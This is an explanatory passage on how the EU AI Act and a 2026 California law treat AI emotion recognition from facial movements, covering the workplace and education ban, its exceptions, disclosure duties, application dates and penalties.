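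Under the Act, a program that outputs 6B+12C, or "Duchenne smile" in the purely muscular sense, describes a movement, while one that outputs "happy" identifies an emotion. This applies even if the program uses a fixed rule that AU6 with AU12 means happiness, because the Commission counts comparing a face with a pre-programmed emotion as identification. The label "genuine smile" probably also counts as identifying an emotion, since vendors use it to mean that the person feels happy.

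Whether a system counts as emotion recognition under the EU AI Act depends more on what it infers than on which muscle it measures. AU6, the cheek raiser, is also part of the expression of pain, which Recital 18 treats as a physical state and not an emotion. A hospital program that used AU6 to detect pain would therefore fall outside the Act's definition, while one that used it to detect joy would fall inside.

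### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. One reason for the ban is the weak science. Recital 44 lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues applied the same three criteria in their 2019 review, which the Commission's guidelines cite. These weaknesses apply equally to systems that read customers' faces, but the ban covers only work and education because employees and students have less power to refuse.

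The European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to cover shops, remote work, volunteers and job applicants. The table shows how its guidelines treat some common uses.

| Use | Treatment under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Counting a newsreader's smiles | Not emotion recognition |
| Detecting a driver's fatigue | Not emotion recognition |
| Tracking supermarket employees' happiness by camera | Banned |
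| Recognising applicants' emotions during recruitment | Banned |
| Inferring students' interest in a lesson | Banned |
| Tracking the emotions of a call centre's customers | Outside this ban, but high-risk |

The exceptions are narrow. Therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices. The safety exception covers only protecting life and health, so an employer can't use it to prevent theft. Measuring employees' general stress, burnout or job satisfaction remains banned. An employer may measure anxiety where it creates a specific danger, such as around hazardous machinery, but may not reuse the data to assess performance. The guidelines also allow emotion recognition for an employee's own training if the results don't reach human resources staff or affect the person's job.

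Detecting a smile isn't in itself emotion recognition, so this ban doesn't clearly cover a door that opens only for smiling employees. The employer requires a facial movement but infers no feeling from it. The ban therefore protects employees more from unreliable inferences about their feelings than from having to look cheerful. Data protection law still applies to the door, and the position would change if the employer used missing smiles to judge who was discontented. The Commission also warns employers against evading the ban by calling an inferred emotion an "attitude".

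### Customers, audiences and the current dates

Outside work and education, companies may infer emotions from faces, for example to choose what an advertising screen shows. The Act classes these systems as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, data governance and human oversight. It also bans harmful manipulation in any setting. A studio that used AU6 and AU12 to judge how much an audience enjoyed a film would come under the high-risk rules, but counting smiles without inferring enjoyment would not be emotion recognition.

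Companies must also tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition. The European Commission says this duty applies from 2 August 2026, and it published guidelines on the duty in July. *EU AI Act update*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, gives as examples a wearable device that infers mood and a game that captures a player's expressions. This notice lets people object or leave, but it doesn't make the inference more accurate.

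The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

- 2 February 2025: the bans, including the one on inferring emotions at work and in education, began to apply.
- 2 August 2026: most of the Act's other rules began to apply, and enforcement began.
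- 2 December 2027: the high-risk rules covering emotion recognition begin to apply.

Companies that read customers' faces must therefore tell them so, but do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The amendments also added bans on AI-generated sexual images and, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), kept the law's main provisions. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine for breaking the new bans as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to the ban on inferring emotions.

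### California's law

California adopted its own workplace ban on 30 September 2026. The law forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict anyone's emotional state (GovBuddy, *AB 1883*, 2026). It also covers tools that collect employees' communications and activities, so it is broader than the ban on predicting emotions from biometric data described in Associated Press' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). A program that inferred a worker's mood from emails could therefore break the California law while falling outside the EU's definition.

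The California law is narrower in other respects. It defines an employee as someone an employer employs and doesn't mention applicants, so it may not cover job interviews. It covers schools only as employers. It allows surveillance tools used to ensure safety and exempts some work under federal aviation, defence and space rules. Employers face a penalty of up to $500 per violation, which is much less than the EU's maximum but could add up if a court counted every employee or scan separately.

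The law has no separate exception for detecting expressions. A camera that only counted smiles would probably remain legal, because the ban concerns emotional states. An employer who used the count to measure how happy staff were would be making the inference that the law forbids. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, so employers will probably have to comply from the start of 2027.
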